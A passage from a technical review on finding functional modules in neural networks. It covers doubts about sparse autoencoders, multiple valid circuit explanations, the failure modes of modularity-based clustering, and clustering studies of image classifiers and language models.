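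Another reply was that human-readable concepts are valuable even if the model divides them differently. For example, the effect of "blue" on the output can be worked out from the effects of "blue square" and "blue circle". The Apollo researchers answered that the same defence would justify working with raw neurons, which describe the activations perfectly. They also agreed that their examples do not rule out activation-based methods. When several colours and several shapes are active at once, separate features for colour and shape become the sparser description, and a well-tuned SAE should find them. They still objected that the sparsest description need not be the one the model uses.

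Experiments give the argument some support. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can yield features with interpretability scores similar to those from trained transformers. The random networks have learned nothing, so their interpretable features must come from the data or the architecture.

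Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, cast doubt on the reply about interventions. They built SAEs whose feature directions or activation patterns were restricted to random values. These SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. On synthetic data with known features, three of the four SAE designs tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. A good score on reconstruction or editing is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features a model uses.

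### More than one valid explanation

Even with complete access to a network, researchers may be unable to identify a unique set of units for each job. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR. They removed combinations of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits (parts of the network) that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 different ways.

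They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons whose activations matched the intermediate steps. They counted a match only if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. Even under this strict test, they found 159 ways to place the algorithms in the network, with at least one for each algorithm.

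As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so a network with many tasks may be less ambiguous than its size suggests. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

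These counts overstate the problem for recovering modules. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection, but groupings that differ so little would have an ARI close to 1. For modules, it matters more whether sets with no units in common can do the same job.

Yavuz tested this in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using two-step questions. One question led from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the final answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons and overwrote their activations with values from the first step alone, which usually made the model rank the intermediate answer ("Simba") above the final one ("Scar"). Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the twelve. In 17 of the 28 cases where overwriting the full set reversed the ranking, there were two subsets with no neuron in common, and overwriting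 either one also reversed it.

Such alternatives appeared in 13 of 15 cases where the model had low confidence in its original answer, but in only 4 of 13 high-confidence cases, although Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two groups after looking at some of the data. The search covered only twelve neurons per question, so it could not rule out further alternatives elsewhere in the network.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits were also not unique in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, since circuits with different structures implemented identical functions. This suggests that a module's function may be easier to identify than the components that belong to it.

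Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation must be unique. If it only has to predict and control a network's behaviour, several explanations may serve equally well. An auditor who wants to remove a harmful ability needs more than that, because disabling one set of units may leave another that can produce the same behaviour.

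## When do clustering methods miss modules or report ones that are not there?

Clustering methods tend to miss modules that are small relative to the whole graph, share units with other modules, or sit inside larger ones. They report false modules because they search many possible divisions for the one that scores best, and almost any random graph has some division that scores well. Using more inputs does not fix either problem, because both depend on the score the method maximises and on how researchers prepare the matrix being clustered.

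### Small modules merged into larger groups

Maximising modularity can merge modules that are obviously separate, as Fortunato and Barthélemy showed in *Resolution limit in community detection*. Their example is a ring of $K$ cliques (fully linked groups). Each clique has $m$ nodes and a single link to each of its two neighbours, so its total degree is $d = m(m-1)+2$, and the total for the graph is $2W = Kd$. Merging two groups with totals $d_A$ and $d_B$ and $e$ links between them changes $Q$ by $1/W$ times

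$$e - \gamma \frac{d_A d_B}{2W}.$$

For neighbouring cliques this is $1 - \gamma d/K$. With the usual $\gamma = 1$, merging raises the score whenever $K > m(m-1)+2$, which is 22 for cliques of five nodes. In a ring of 30 such cliques, the correct division scores 0.876 and a division into pairs scores 0.888. In a ring of 1,000, the highest-scoring division puts ten cliques in each group. In general, two modules joined by one link can merge if each has fewer than about $\sqrt{W/2}$ internal links, where $W$ is the number of links in the graph.

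A full co-activation matrix is less prone to this problem than a sparse graph. In *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) spread the total weight of the links between cliques in the ring evenly over all pairs of cliques, and merging then never raised the score. But real modules are not all equally related. Suppose a layer has 100 equal modules, uncorrelated except for two whose signals have correlation $r$. By the formula above, those two merge when $r$ exceeds about 1/100, and modules for French and for law could easily be that closely related.

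Raising $\gamma$ separates them, but there is no general rule for how far to raise it. *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, by Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues, concludes that a single global criterion seems unable to find all the groups when their sizes vary widely.

The Constant Potts Model removes the dependence on the size of the graph. Merging groups of $n_A$ and $n_B$ nodes with $e$ links between them changes its score by $e - \gamma n_A n_B$, so they merge only if the density of those links exceeds $\gamma$. Cliques of $m$ nodes in the ring stay separate if $\gamma > 1/m^2$, however many there are. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, call a method resolution-limit-free if any collection of groups from its best division is still the best division when the rest of the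 graph is deleted. They prove that the Constant Potts Model has this property and that modularity does not.

The property guarantees less than its name suggests. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) points out that a method that returns the connected pieces of a graph also has the property, yet it would return the whole ring as one group. A graph can also contain modules that no single value of $\gamma$ will find together. Two cliques of five nodes joined by one link have a density of 0.04 between them, so $\gamma$ must be above 0.04 to keep them apart. If the same graph contains a module of 1,000 nodes with an internal density of 0.02, $\gamma$ must be below 0.02 to keep that module whole. This supports Shilov and colleagues' decision to pool groups from six values of $\gamma$.

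### Link weights that hide the groups

Variable link weights make groups harder to detect. Take the planted partition with two equal groups, mean degree $c$ and surplus $\Delta$ of links inside the group, and give each link a random weight $w$ that is unrelated to the groups. A node's signal is then $\Delta \langle w \rangle$, and the chance variation is $\sqrt{c \langle w^2 \rangle}$. Detection requires

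$$\Delta > \sqrt{c\, \frac{\langle w^2 \rangle}{\langle w \rangle^2}}.$$

Radicchi and colleagues derive this condition from the top eigenvalue of the modularity matrix. When all weights are equal, the threshold is $\sqrt{c}$, the same as for an unweighted network. Exponentially distributed weights raise it by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, whatever their mean. The next table applies their formulas to a mean degree of 128.

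| Link weights | Smallest detectable surplus |
|---|---|
| Constant | 11.3 |
| Poisson, mean 5 | 12.4 |
| Geometric, mean 5 | 15.2 |
| Exponential, any mean | 16.0 |
| Poisson, mean 0.5 | 19.6 |
| +1 or −1, three-quarters positive | 22.6 |

Simulations with 1,024 nodes per group matched the predictions well for constant, Poisson and exponential weights. With the Leiden algorithm, the three weight distributions ranked in the same order whether there were two groups or 16.

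The first row also applies when an analyst discards the weights. If exponential weights carry no information about the groups, keeping them raises the required surplus from 11.3 to 16. But if the groups differ only in their weights, discarding the weights removes the whole signal. An analyst who does not know the modules will rarely know which case applies. Weights whose standard deviation is three times their mean raise the threshold by a factor of about 3.2. Radicchi and colleagues suggest that taking logarithms or ranks might reduce the damage from very large weights, but they leave testing this to future work.

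According to the same paper, correlation matrices approach the constant-weight case as the number of inputs grows. This assumes that all pairs of units in a module have the same true correlation. Structural noise would keep the weights uneven no matter how many inputs researchers record.

### Modules that share units or contain other modules

Louvain, Leiden and ordinary spectral clustering put every unit in exactly one group. *Benchmarking Adiabatic Quantum Optimization for Complex Network Analysis* (2016) compares this to assigning a person to only one of a workplace, a church or a sports team. It also notes that a node bridging two groups can go in either without changing the modularity.

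Maximizing modularity can badly distort overlapping modules. In a small example, two modules have ten units each and share five of them, so there are 15 units in all, and two units are linked if they share a module. Twenty divisions tie for the highest modularity, and each puts two of the shared units with one module and three with the other. If the graph also has a third module of ten units with no links to the first two, the best division merges the overlapping modules into one group of 15. An auditor who used these groups to disable one of the overlapping modules would disable only part of it in the first graph and both modules in the second.

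When modules are nested, a division that groups the wrong submodules together can have almost the same modularity as the correct one. Suppose one module consists of submodules $a$ and $b$, and another of $c$ and $d$. If the submodules have similar total degrees, regrouping them as $\{a, c\}$ and $\{b, d\}$ lowers the modularity only by the difference in link weight between the two pairings, which can be tiny. Good and colleagues simulated a balanced hierarchy of 256 nodes and found that nearly all the high-scoring divisions mixed submodules from different levels.

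### High scores in random graphs

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* that a sparse graph with no real groups can have a modularity above 0.3 or 0.4, the rule-of-thumb threshold for real groups. Their example is a random graph of 200 nodes in which every pair has a 2% chance of a link. A typical division into seven equal groups has about eight links inside each group, but the best has about 36, which gives a modularity of roughly 0.49. Any particular division is extremely unlikely to have so many internal links, but the algorithm looks for the best of about $10^{165}$ ways to divide the nodes into seven groups.

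The modularity of a division into two groups is $s^\top B s / 4W$, where $s_i = \pm 1$ records the group of node $i$ and $B$ is the modularity matrix. In a random graph without real groups, the largest eigenvalue of $B$ is about $2\sqrt{c}$, the edge of the noise band, so the modularity cannot exceed about $1/\sqrt{c}$. McDiarmid and Skerman proved in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs* (2018) that the maximum over all divisions, with any number of groups, is also of order $1/\sqrt{c}$, as Reichardt and Bornholdt had conjectured in 2006.

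A spurious division can score higher than the true one. The best two-way division of a random graph has a modularity $Q$ of about $0.76/\sqrt{c}$, where $c$ is the mean degree, according to a standard result from the physics of disordered magnets. This gives 0.19 for a mean degree of 16. Planted groups at the detectability threshold, where nodes average 10 links inside their group and 6 outside it, score only 0.125. The best score in a random graph falls as the graph gets denser, so a value of $Q$ that is unremarkable in a sparse co-activation graph can be strong evidence of modules in a denser one.

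Researchers need to compare a clustering score with scores from a null model. In *Spectral estimation for detecting low-dimensional structure in networks using arbitrary null models*, Humphries, Caballero and colleagues (2019) generated weighted networks of 400 nodes with no groups. Both Louvain and a multi-way spectral method reported groups every time. Their alternative generates many networks from a null model and counts only the data's eigenvalues that exceed the range found in those networks. It correctly reported no groups when the null networks were as sparse as the data. With a standard null model that did not preserve sparsity, it always reported groups, even where there were none. So a null model can produce false modules if it differs from the data in a way unrelated to grouping. For trained neural networks, one possible control is a network with random weights.

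### Many divisions with nearly the same score

Even when a network has real modules, a division with a high modularity score $Q$ may not match them. Good and colleagues show that merging two of $K$ similar modules lowers $Q$ by at most $2/K^2$, which is 0.005 for 20 modules. There are at least $2^{K-1}$ ways to combine connected modules, or 524,288 for 20 modules, and many of these combinations score almost as well as the correct division.

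In a sample of high-scoring divisions of the 482-node metabolic network of the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*, the largest groups varied between divisions, as did the small ones. Keeping only the nine largest groups in each division and pooling the rest reduced the average distance between divisions by just 0.05%.

Bhamidi, Gamarnik and colleagues (2026) proved a more reassuring result in *The Stochastic Block Model Has the Overlap Graph Property for Modularity*. In a planted partition with a fixed number of groups and a high enough mean degree, any division into $K$ groups whose modularity is close enough to the maximum is also close to the true division. The theorem applies when the modularity is within $2/K^2$ of the maximum, multiplied by a factor below 1 that depends on the contrast between groups. For 100 modules this margin is less than 0.0002, so the theorem is compatible with what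 Good and colleagues observed.

The same paper explains how a search can get stuck. With four planted groups, the true division scores 0.75 times the contrast factor, and a "decoy" that merges two of the groups scores 0.625 times that factor. Getting from the decoy to the true division one node at a time requires passing through divisions that score at most about 0.583 times the factor. That is below the decoy's score, so a search that moves single nodes and accepts only improvements cannot get there. Louvain and Leiden also move whole groups, which helps them avoid getting stuck in some of these cases.

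Combining many high-scoring divisions is not a reliable remedy. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018) found that one method based on this idea performed poorly at both predicting missing links and describing existing ones.

### Cut-offs that create clusters

Applying a cut-off to a correlation matrix can create clusters in pure noise, because the correlations among three units constrain each other. Suppose there are no modules, and a researcher measures correlations over 100 independent inputs and links two units if their correlation is above 0.3. About 0.12% of pairs pass by chance. But if unit 2 is linked to both unit 1 and unit 3, the correlation between units 1 and 3 is centred on the product of the other two correlations, which is about 0.11. Units 1 and 3 are then linked about 1.5% of the time, 13 times the base rate. The graph therefore has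 more triangles than it would if its links were placed at random, and a method that uses random placement as its baseline can report the extra triangles as small modules.

With 10,000 inputs and the same cut-off of three standard errors, the factor falls to about 1.4. Structural noise has the same effect but does not shrink as inputs are added. If a layer's true correlations vary as they would for random weights on 100 input directions, a cut-off at three times that spread leaves the factor near 13 even with unlimited inputs.

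Using a single correlation cut-off for the whole matrix also hides real modules. MacMahon and Garlaschelli note in *Community detection for correlation matrices* that it removes any module whose internal correlations are weak compared with the strongest in the data, even if they are much stronger than the module's correlations with other modules.

### A null model for correlations

Keeping the full correlation matrix and maximising ordinary modularity has its own problem, which is that the null term is wrong. Scale every unit's activation $x_i$ to mean 0 and variance 1, and let $x_{tot}$ be the sum over all units. The row sum of the correlation matrix is then $k_i = \mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_{tot})$, and the total is $2W = \mathrm{Var}(x_{tot})$. MacMahon and Garlaschelli show that the null term becomes

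$$\frac{k_i k_j}{2W} = \mathrm{Corr}(x_i, x_{tot})\, \mathrm{Corr}(x_j, x_{tot}).$$

The expected correlation between two independent units is zero, but this expression is largest for units in large modules, because those modules contribute most to the total.

They illustrate the bias with 1,000 series in eight groups of 4 to 502 members, with perfect correlation inside groups and none between them. The null term is 0.75 for two members of the largest group, so their correlation of 1 counts as only 0.25 above expectation. As a result, large modules are split more readily than small ones. If the largest group consisted of two halves, maximizing modularity would split it whenever the correlation between the halves was below about 0.54. The group of 32 would be split only if that correlation was below 0.001. Changing $\gamma$ rescales all the null terms by the same factor, so it cannot correct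 the relative bias.

The replacement comes from random matrix theory. MacMahon and Garlaschelli split the correlation matrix $C$ into three parts according to its eigenvalues. $C^{noise}$ contains those up to the top of the Marchenko-Pastur band, $C^{global}$ contains the largest one, and the remainder holds the groups. The new score is

$$Q = \frac{1}{2W} \sum_{ij} \left( C_{ij} - C^{noise}_{ij} - C^{global}_{ij} \right) \delta_{g_i g_j}.$$

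For 445 American stocks over 2,500 trading days, the band of eigenvalues expected from noise ends at about 2, while the largest eigenvalue, which reflects the whole market, is about 175. If no signal drives all the units together, the analyst leaves out $C^{global}$, the component for such a signal.

Merging two groups raises this score whenever the total filtered correlation between them is positive, so in the best division every pair of groups has a total of zero or less. This helps an investor who wants to spread risk, but in neural networks it would merge modules whose signals are only slightly correlated. MacMahon and Garlaschelli offer a way to separate them again by rerunning the method inside each group with a null model calculated for that group alone. This can also uncover nested modules.

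The filter removes only sampling noise. For 14,336 neurons and ten million independent inputs, the noise band ends at an eigenvalue of 1.08. If the layer's weights were random and its input had 4,096 equally strong directions, the true correlation matrix would have eigenvalues up to about 8.2 without any modules. The filter would keep most of the 4,096 non-zero eigenvalues as if they were signal. Estimating the band by shuffling each neuron's activations over inputs would not help, because shuffling destroys the correlations produced by the random weights along with those produced by any modules.

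### Fitting a model or describing the graph

Tiago Peixoto, a network scientist, argues that most of these errors come from using descriptive methods for inferential purposes. A descriptive method, such as modularity maximisation, looks for a division of the graph with some desirable property. An inferential method fits a model of how the graph arose and tests whether groups are needed to explain it. In a review, Peixoto (2021) concludes that using descriptive methods for inference gives misleading answers and that researchers should generally prefer inferential methods. Many researchers are surprised and concerned when a descriptive method finds groups in a random graph. In *Hidden models and latent compression in community detection*, Peixoto (2024) argues that this reaction shows their aim was inferential.

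One form of inference chooses the division that gives the shortest description of the graph, including the description of the groups. The random graph of Guimerà and colleagues shows how this prevents false modules. Links are more common inside its seven groups, so knowing the groups shortens the list of links by about 380 bits. But recording which group each of the 200 nodes belongs to takes about 560 bits. Including the groups therefore makes the total description longer, so the method reports no modules.

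Descriptive methods also correspond to models, although their users may not realise it. Peixoto describes work with Alec Kirkley that recovers these implicit models and measures how well they compress more than 500 real networks. A model that uses only the observed degrees and has no groups compressed the data better than modularity in 45% of the networks and better than Infomap, another popular descriptive method, in 60%. Variants of the stochastic block model compressed better than modularity in 96%. The approach can also choose the resolution parameter $\gamma$ that gives the most compression, which would deal with both the resolution limit and the false modules.

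The main reply is that networks differ too much for one approach to suit them all. Peel, Larremore and Clauset, in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (2016), call the diversity of definitions of a community a strength, because different processes produce different networks. They also proved that all methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible pairing of graphs and groups (a "no free lunch" theorem). Peixoto answers that nearly all those pairings have no structure, so the average is irrelevant to networks that anyone would want to study.

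A more practical defence is that descriptive methods are useful for exploration. Peixoto objects mainly to drawing inferences from them. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit* found that modularity and spectral methods needed less data than most others to describe the observed links, and that most methods of every kind overfitted or underfitted to some degree. A researcher who goes on to test each candidate module by disabling its units can tolerate false ones, because each results only in a failed experiment. This defence does not cover claims that a network has a certain number of modules or that training created them, because those claims would not hold if the graph were random.

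Inferential methods can still report false modules in co-activation data if they use a block model with independent links. Correlations produce extra triangles of linked units even when there are no modules, and fitting such a model may add groups to account for them. Fitting a model directly to the activations, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, avoids this mistake.

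## What have researchers found by clustering trained networks?

Clustering has found groups of neurons with recognisable functions, such as six neurons that make a language model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The groups found so far account for a small part of what networks do. Trained networks tend to divide into clusters more cleanly than scrambled copies of themselves, but often by a small margin. In about half of the studies below, researchers switched neurons off to see what the clusters did, while in the rest they only described the clusters.

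### Clusters in the weights

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues clustered the neurons of image classifiers using only the networks' weights. They linked neurons in adjacent layers by the size of the weight between them and used spectral clustering to find 12 clusters. They scored the result by its normalised cut, which is the sum of the shares of each cluster's link weight that lead outside the cluster. Dividing this sum by 12 gives the average share per cluster.

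A low score might reflect only a few very large weights, so Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network the same way, and repeated this 50 times (100 times for the largest networks). The table converts some of their scores into the average share of link weight that leaves a cluster.

| Network | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 83.5% | 84.7% |
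| Fully connected, handwritten digits, with dropout and pruning | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| VGG, small photographs, with pruning | 67.8% | 30.0% |
| VGG, small photographs, with dropout and pruning | 52.8% | 66.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 34.4% | 34.9% |

Combining dropout, which silences random neurons during training, with pruning, which removed 90% of the weights, produced some of the clearest clusters. Without dropout, the pruned VGG network was far less clusterable than its shuffled copies.

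The ResNet-50 difference is statistically significant but small. Half a percentage point is dozens of times the standard deviation of the shuffled scores, so chance can't explain it, but a third of the link weight still crosses between clusters, almost the same share as in a shuffled network. Results also depend on the number of clusters. With only two clusters, none of 40 fully connected networks beat its shuffled copies, whereas nearly all did with four, seven or ten.

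Some of the clustering seems to come from learning. Networks trained on 60,000 random images with random labels, which they could not memorise, were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. With 3,000 such images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and became more clusterable than their shuffled copies.

The task also affected how clusterable a network was. In one experiment, each image contained two digits side by side, and the network had to output the last digit of their sum. Processing the two halves separately would help with this task. After pruning, 70.5% of link weight left its cluster, compared with 76.5% in shuffled copies. When both halves always showed the same digit, the gap was only about one percentage point. Contrary to a second prediction, networks trained on two unrelated kinds of image were no more clusterable than networks trained only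 on the kind that produced stronger clustering.

This study is purely descriptive. Filan and colleagues did not disable any clusters, so their results leave open whether the clusters had functions.

### Disabling clusters in image classifiers

An overlapping team, Hod and colleagues, tested whether clusters had functions by disabling them. They clustered networks by weights and, separately, by correlated activations, using 16 clusters for small networks and 32 for large ones. They split every cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random, equally sized sets of neurons from the same layer.

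The first test measured a cluster's importance by how much accuracy fell when its neurons were disconnected. More clusters than expected ranked among the most important in their comparison groups. The statistic for this would be 0.98 by chance, and it ranged from 1.30 to 1.89 for activation-based clusters across five kinds of network. A few clusters mattered a great deal, but many mattered very little, and the typical one was often no more important than a random set of neurons. In VGG-16, removing an activation-based cluster reduced accuracy by roughly a quarter more than removing random neurons did, but in most of the other networks it reduced accuracy slightly less.

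The second test measured coherence, meaning whether the neurons in a cluster respond to related things. Hod and colleagues used optimisation to create an image that excited each cluster as strongly as possible. In a VGG network trained on small photographs, these images excited activation-based clusters about twice as strongly as random sets of neurons. Some of this advantage comes from the clustering method, which groups neurons with correlated activations, and such neurons are easier to excite together. Weight-based clusters, which aren't chosen this way, did about as well as random sets or worse in the same network.

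The clusters did not correspond to the image classes that the networks had learned to recognise. If a cluster specialised in ships, removing it should reduce accuracy on ships far more than on other classes. But in every network tested, removing a cluster reduced accuracy more evenly across classes than removing random neurons did.

Lange and colleagues compared upstream similarity (how units respond to inputs) with downstream similarity (how they affect outputs). They trained many small fully connected networks, computed several similarity measures of each type between the hidden units, and clustered the units by maximising modularity. The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other about the clusters, as did the downstream measures, but the two types agreed little with each other. Two researchers could therefore cluster the same layer, one by correlation and one by attribution, and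 find different modules without either making a mistake. Lange and colleagues did not disable clusters, so their study does not show which type of measure comes closer to the network's functional modules. They also found that dropout greatly increased modularity, in line with the results on weights.

### Highly enmeshed clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) give a less optimistic account of the weights in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. They measured clusterability as the fraction of a layer's squared weights that fall inside clusters. For $k$ arbitrary clusters of equal size, this is about $1/k$. Spectral clustering of a convolutional network into two clusters reached only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for arbitrary clusters. They called the clusters "highly enmeshed". A small language model, Pythia-70m, gave similar results. Grouping weights whose gradients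 were similar during training helped slightly.

Even 0.6 may overstate how modular the network is, because spectral clustering would usually score above 0.5 on shuffled weights too, for the same reason that random graphs can have high modularity. This fits the earlier finding that networks divided into two clusters did no better than their shuffled copies. The two studies disagree more about what counts as modular than about the facts. A small, reliable difference is enough to show that training leaves a trace in the weights, but studying each cluster separately requires the links between clusters to be weak.

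Golechha and colleagues then tried to create separable clusters by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded clusterability. A small transformer learned modular addition perfectly with every component fully divided into clusters. To test whether separate clusters had separate functions, they ran models with one cluster active and the others set to zero, then with only that cluster set to zero.

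In an image classifier with four clusters, one cluster could recognise trucks on its own, and the model failed on trucks without it. But clusters in models trained without the extra term also specialised in particular classes, so separating the weights did not explain the specialisation. In the language model Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, clusters did not specialise by topic with or without the extra term. The main benefit was smaller circuits. When the researchers pruned the connections that each image class did not need, the ordinary model kept 61% more parameters on average than the clustered one.

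### Features and neurons grouped by kind of text

In language models, clusters based on activity often correspond to kinds of text. Li and colleagues clustered the SAE features of Gemma-2-2b by how often they fired in the same block of text, using 50,000 documents. With two clusters, spectral clustering separated features active on code and mathematics from those active on English prose. With three, it mainly split the prose cluster into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers.

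They tested whether features that fire together also point in similar directions. First, they clustered the features again by the angles between their directions and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above that for randomly permuted cluster labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's co-occurrence cluster from its direction, and it scored 74 standard deviations above a baseline that used random directions. Of the five co-occurrence measures they tried, the phi coefficient matched the geometry best.

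Those figures leave little doubt that co-occurrence and direction are related, but they don't show that the features in a cluster work together. Two features can share a block because both are common in scientific papers, even if they contribute to different predictions. The researchers also chose the number of clusters themselves and ran no causal test.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped neurons and texts at the same time. They recorded the feedforward neurons in every layer of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 8,400 texts. The texts came in equal numbers from seven categories, such as coding, translation and ethics. The entry $A_{ij}$ was neuron $i$'s average absolute activation on text $j$, in standard deviations from that neuron's mean. Their algorithm looks for $K$ modules, each pairing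 a set of neurons $U_k$ with a set of texts $S_k$, that maximise

$$\frac{\sum_k \sum_{i \in U_k,\, j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|} \;\times\; \frac{K}{\sum_k 1/(|U_k||S_k|)}.$$

The first factor in the score is the average activation of neurons on the texts paired with them. The second is small if any module is tiny, which prevents the algorithm from putting nearly everything in one module. The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering, moves each neuron to the module where it raises the score most, does the same for each text, and repeats until nothing moves.

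In the largest model with ten modules, the algorithm grouped neurons that were on average 0.70 standard deviations more active on their own module's texts than on texts in general, compared with 0.64 for k-means. The algorithm also beat five standard clustering methods on the full score, as expected, because it was the only one that optimised that score.

A fairer comparison used each module's average activation to predict the category of texts, including 1,400 that the algorithm had not seen. With 15 modules, a linear classifier was right on 82% of the unseen texts, compared with 79% for the best standard method and 14% for random guessing. Every standard method except spectral clustering scored above 74%, which suggests that almost any reasonable grouping of neurons retains information about the category. The comparison did not include random groups of neurons, which would have tested this.

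When Yu and colleagues increased the number of modules from 10 to 20, an algorithmic programming module split into several, including one for code analysis and debugging. The split resembles a hierarchy of skills, but nobody tested whether disabling a module removes the skill it is labelled with. The labels came from a language model that summarised the texts on which each module was most active. The modules are "decoupled" in the sense that no neuron belongs to two of them, which the method requires of every solution.

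### Swapping one country for another

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the causal effects of their modules in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and a sparse autoencoder for each layer. Their method needs only a handful of prompts, such as three sentences naming the capitals of other countries followed by "The capital city of China is".

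For each prompt, they kept the five most active features at every token. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9. After removing features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general text, they treated each connected piece of the graph as a candidate module.

A correlation measured over a few dozen tokens would be far too noisy to reveal weak modules. Here it mostly picks out features that fire on the same words, such as two features that fire only on "China" and so have a correlation near 1. Some of the resulting modules may therefore be a single representation carried from layer to layer, not several parts working together.

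Most candidates had little effect when the researchers set their features to zero, but two or three per prompt changed the output strongly. Without the China module, the model answered the question about China's capital with other capitals, such as Madrid and Warsaw. The researchers then removed one module and amplified another. When they amplified the Nigeria module in place of China's, the model answered a question about China's capital with "Abuja". They tested these swaps on prompts worded differently from those used to find the modules. The table shows how often the model gave the intended new answer.

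| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translations of 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transformations of 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

A concept is a country or word, and a relation is what the question asks about it, such as its capital or its French translation. Steering towards synonyms, antonyms or the past tense never worked, but steering towards a verb's first letter worked 81% of the time. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle the relations where steering failed.

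A baseline that used only the single most influential feature for each concept or relation succeeded on the country questions 83%, 83% and 75% of the time. Using whole modules raised these rates by 10 to 15 percentage points, so one feature was enough for most of the effect.

Removing a country or country-fact module left accuracy on the other country questions at 100% and reduced translation accuracy only to 93%. The verb modules were much less specific, and removing them cut accuracy to 73% on country questions and 64% on translation.

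The researchers chose the final modules by hand, using different rules for different tasks. For translation and verbs they merged several candidates, and for verbs they used whichever version steered best. Some of the success therefore comes from their selection rather than the clustering. Published descriptions of the features didn't help much with the selection. None of the modules for Spain contained a feature whose description mentioned Spain.

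Steering is also weaker evidence about the model's own organisation than it seems. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random components can do as well as trained ones on a test of causal editing. The country modules clearly control the answers, but their features may not be separate units within the model.

### Neuron communities in Llama

In November 2026, Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, carried out the largest search for functional modules so far. They started from attribution instead of activation, worked with ordinary neurons, and did not choose any behaviors in advance.

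Their ten million prompts for Llama-3.1-8B came from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and they added about 470,000 that targeted behaviors such as programming and foreign-language grammar. They scored neurons at the last token only, keeping the top five in each layer. To check the scores, they looked for 28 neurons in layer 18 that earlier work had linked to addition. They found 17 of them among the 40 neurons in that layer with the highest average score on addition prompts, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance.

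The researchers linked two neurons if both were in the top five on at least five of the same prompts and the z-score of that count was at least 8. An average neuron is in the top five on about 3,500 of ten million prompts, so two unrelated average neurons would share about 1.2 prompts by chance. If these chance overlaps follow a Poisson distribution, a z-score of 8 corresponds to about ten shared prompts. The researchers then ran the Leiden algorithm at six resolutions, removed 17 "always on" neurons, which were in the top five on more than 20% of prompts, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

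They tested the communities on another ten million prompts. In each test, they switched off some feedforward neurons in a chosen set of layers and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. If the model was certain of a token, a divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability fell to about 0.5, and 0.2 means it fell to about 0.82.

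| Test | Neurons switched off in the chosen layers | KL divergence required |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

The layer test rules out cases where keeping a group of neurons is sufficient only because their layer contributes nothing to the prediction. A community explains a prompt if it passes all three tests on the same set of layers.

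### The community for "an"

The researchers examined one community in detail. It passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an". Because these prompts might be an easy subset, the researchers also drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without checking whether the community passed the tests on them. They focused on six of the community's neurons, one in each of six layers between layers 2 and 14.

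Switching off these six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while switching off six random neurons had almost no effect. Without the six, the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial". Keeping only the six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053. For some prompts, switching off the six barely changed the predictions. These tended to be set phrases such as "to give you an example", where the rest of the phrase already determines the next word.

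Shilov and colleagues then tried all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in those layers switched off. The layer-14 neuron alone reduced the average divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, but removing it from the full set made almost no difference because the other five compensated. No single neuron was necessary, so a search that disabled one neuron at a time would have missed the mechanism.

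Other communities are less redundant. Removing one neuron from a community that copies names from earlier in the text eliminated most of the community's effect and raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How much the communities explain

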